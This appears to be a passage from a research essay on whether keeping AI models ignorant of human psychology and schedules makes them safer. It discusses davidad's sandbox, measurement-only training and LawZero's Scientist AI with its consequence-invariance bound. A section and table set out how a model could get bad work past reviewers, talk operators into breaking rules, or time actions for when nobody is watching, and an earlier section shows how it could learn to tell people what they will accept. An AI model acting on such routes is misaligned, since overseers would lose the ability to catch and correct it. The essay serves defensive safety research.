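A moderate leak of information about people might do little harm. The worry is that safety would depend on a fixed set of facts staying hidden from a model that keeps getting better at finding them. Cryptographers avoid this kind of design by assuming that an attacker knows how a system works and keeping only the key secret. The owner can replace a leaked key, but nobody can replace human psychology after a model has worked it out.

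The data-processing inequality answers this objection only for facts that are independent of the training data. Real measurements rarely meet that standard, so the objection is strong against a developer who has weakened the weekly cycle in the data and hopes nobody will find it. The objection is weaker for facts that leave almost no trace in the data, such as which promises a Milanese shopkeeper would find suspicious.

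But the model also has to stay ignorant of people after training, so withholding this information is better protection against a few early systems than against the more capable ones that follow. A system only slightly more capable than people might be safe because it couldn't plan a deception without understanding them. A far more capable one, if it had goals, would have reason to learn about the outside world, including the people in it, in order to get resources. Once it could observe or talk to them, it might quickly learn what its training data left out.

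### How much useful work would be left?

The blog post *I’ve updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* claims that developers could combine davidad's sandbox with carefully chosen data and lose no performance. That is plausible for the sandbox. The post quotes davidad, who expects that a laboratory could make its training runs fully repeatable with no noticeable downside. Choosing the data carefully has a much larger downside, because it rules out whole kinds of work.

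Suppose an engineer wants a faster computer chip. To help, an AI needs to know in detail how today's chip factories work, which tools are for sale and how compilers translate code. It also needs a description of what counts as a working chip, and probably some discussion of how much extra heat is acceptable for a given gain in speed. An AI without restrictions could also design the factory, buy the land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for the permits. Only a few narrow parts of this would look the same to davidad's octopuses. Taken literally, davidad's rule excludes even industrial chemistry.

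A model with this restriction could still do some valuable work. Weather models trained only on observations already make forecasts, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without any information about patients. A more general system might work on any problem with a precise test for success, including many in mathematics and engineering. Perhaps it could design a better brain scanner, if someone could describe the problem in terms of physics.

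These examples don't fully answer the objection, because AlphaFold and the weather models are specialists that nobody expected to manipulate anyone. The case for avoiding human models is about much more general systems, which would lose the most from the restriction. A developer who accepts the restriction also has competitors who don't. If one of them builds a dangerous AGI, the first developer's specialist models won't do much to counter it.

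Kumar and Garrabrant raise the related problem that even if a system with no human model mastered theorem proving, or manufacturing that places individual atoms, someone would still have to use that ability to make the future better. Giving a few people enormous power doesn't obviously do that. Kumar and Garrabrant also admit that copying some aspects of human thinking may be the best way to get good performance.

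### Every question contains information

People also give a model information about themselves when they use it. A request for a superconductor that works at 20 °C and one atmosphere of pressure reveals roughly what conditions people live in. A request for a drug that is safe for a 70-kilogram body reveals more, including roughly how much people weigh. If a developer picks each request from 1,000 equally likely ones, each carries about 10 bits of information about what the developer wants. A hundred independent requests carry about 1,000 bits, far more than the labels for Wichers's probe contained.

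Training a system to answer questions is riskier still. If people reward the answers they believe are correct, the system could learn either to report what it has worked out about the world or to predict which answers people will accept. Both earn the same reward as long as people are right. A system with no information about people should find honest reporting easier, which is a good argument for withholding that information. But each rewarded answer also shows what people believe, so with enough examples the system can learn to predict their judgments even if its original data contained nothing about people.

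A developer can limit what the model learns during use by freezing it after training and wiping its memory after each request, so that no copy sees more than one. This wouldn't suit a long project, where an engineer wants to tell the model what was wrong with yesterday's design.

### Scientist AI: understanding people without having goals

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded LawZero, wants safety to come mainly from how developers train a model. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say that developers can reduce risk by limiting what a system knows, what it can do or how far ahead it can plan. But the Scientist AI they propose would learn about everything, including people. They argue that a system can model agents scientifically without being an agent itself.

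In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a combination of affordances (the actions available to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. They want a highly intelligent system with few affordances and almost no goals. Training a model only on measurement data limits its intelligence instead.

In LawZero's view, training a model to please people means training it to "care" about the consequences of its answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes preventing this with a rule called consequence invariance. Under this rule, developers train the predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward or select a version because of what happens after someone uses its answers. If an answer affects the world, the effect can go into a later dataset, but only as an ordinary observation.

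Wiblin, summarising a 2026 interview with Bengio, compares the result to a weather model that doesn't care what the weather is. The comparison also complicates the case for ignorance. A real weather model is harmless partly because it has no information about psychology, but also because its developers trained it only to predict a fixed archive. A measurement-only model trained the same way would already mostly satisfy consequence invariance. If it turned out to be safe, it would be hard to tell how much of its safety came from its ignorance.

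Knowing about people creates one problem that a weather model mostly avoids. A forecast that a bank will fail can make it fail, so a predictor could become accurate by causing what it predicts. A rain forecast doesn't change the rain, though it might change traffic. Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking the predictor how likely an event would be for each answer it could give, without rewarding it for what follows. They say getting accurate replies to such questions is still an open problem.

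A Scientist AI could estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was too high. A model without information about people couldn't do this job, because recognising a fraudulent email as harmful, for example, requires predicting how the reader is likely to react.

### How strong is the safety argument?

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if it would make a serious harm too likely even with this kind of check in place. Under their assumptions, they prove a bound:

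probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The researchers group all possible predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

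They expect R to be tiny because a serious plot needs many wrong judgements that fit together. Suppose a plan works only if thirty safety checks all come out too low, and each has a one in ten chance of doing so by accident. If the errors were independent, all thirty would come out too low once in 10³⁰ tries. But real errors often share a cause. If a predictor wrongly classed a certain gas as harmless, it might get every check involving that gas wrong.

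C is the harder number to defend. Bengio and colleagues argue that it should be small because training doesn't reward a predictor for its effects on the world, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This is plausible, but nobody has measured C for a real system. The researchers also don't yet have a complete method for labelling the training data, and they accept that a predictor could have beliefs that never appear in its stated reasoning. The bound doesn't cover deliberate misuse or agents built around the predictor.

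Fornasiere and colleagues think a public version might need only two restrictions. Users could ask only for facts, and they couldn't ask how an agent would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug. Their plan restricts the questions but leaves information about people in the model, whereas a measurement-only model would accept any question but lack the information to answer some of them. Removing information about people would do little to prevent this kind of misuse, because a model could still be very good at chemistry without any information about chemists.

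### Which knowledge is dangerous?

Different dangers depend on different levels of knowledge about people, so a leak that matters for one may be irrelevant to another.

| Danger | Knowledge that would help most |
|---|---|
| Getting bad work past reviewers | What they notice and approve of (level 5) |
| Talking an operator into breaking a rule | What that person trusts and fears (level 5) |
| Acting while nobody is watching | When people work and sleep (level 3) |
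| Attacking a population | Where people live and what they depend on (levels 2 and 4) |

*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that manipulation and deception require theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. Physical measurements can reveal city sizes and rush hours, but they contain much less information about psychology, so a model trained only on them should be much worse at manipulation than a language model of similar ability.

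Schedules matter more for hiding, because a system that knew when its operators went home could wait until then to do something they would stop. davidad's sandbox has no clock, so a model inside it couldn't tell whether it was Sunday. But a forecasting model needs fresh readings, and fresh readings of city noise or NO2 would work as a clock. The developer could withhold those two and still supply air pressure.

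Maps of where people live are the hardest information to remove, and removing them would add little protection. A person planning an attack already has a map, and a model can't use one unless it can act. Limiting what the system can do would probably do more to prevent attacks than filtering its data.

The same paper calls theory of mind "dual-use", because an AI that understands what people want can also help them cooperate or settle a dispute. Removing it would make a model worse at both manipulation and mediation. A laboratory that wants a better battery might accept this, but a hospital that wants an AI to talk to patients couldn't.
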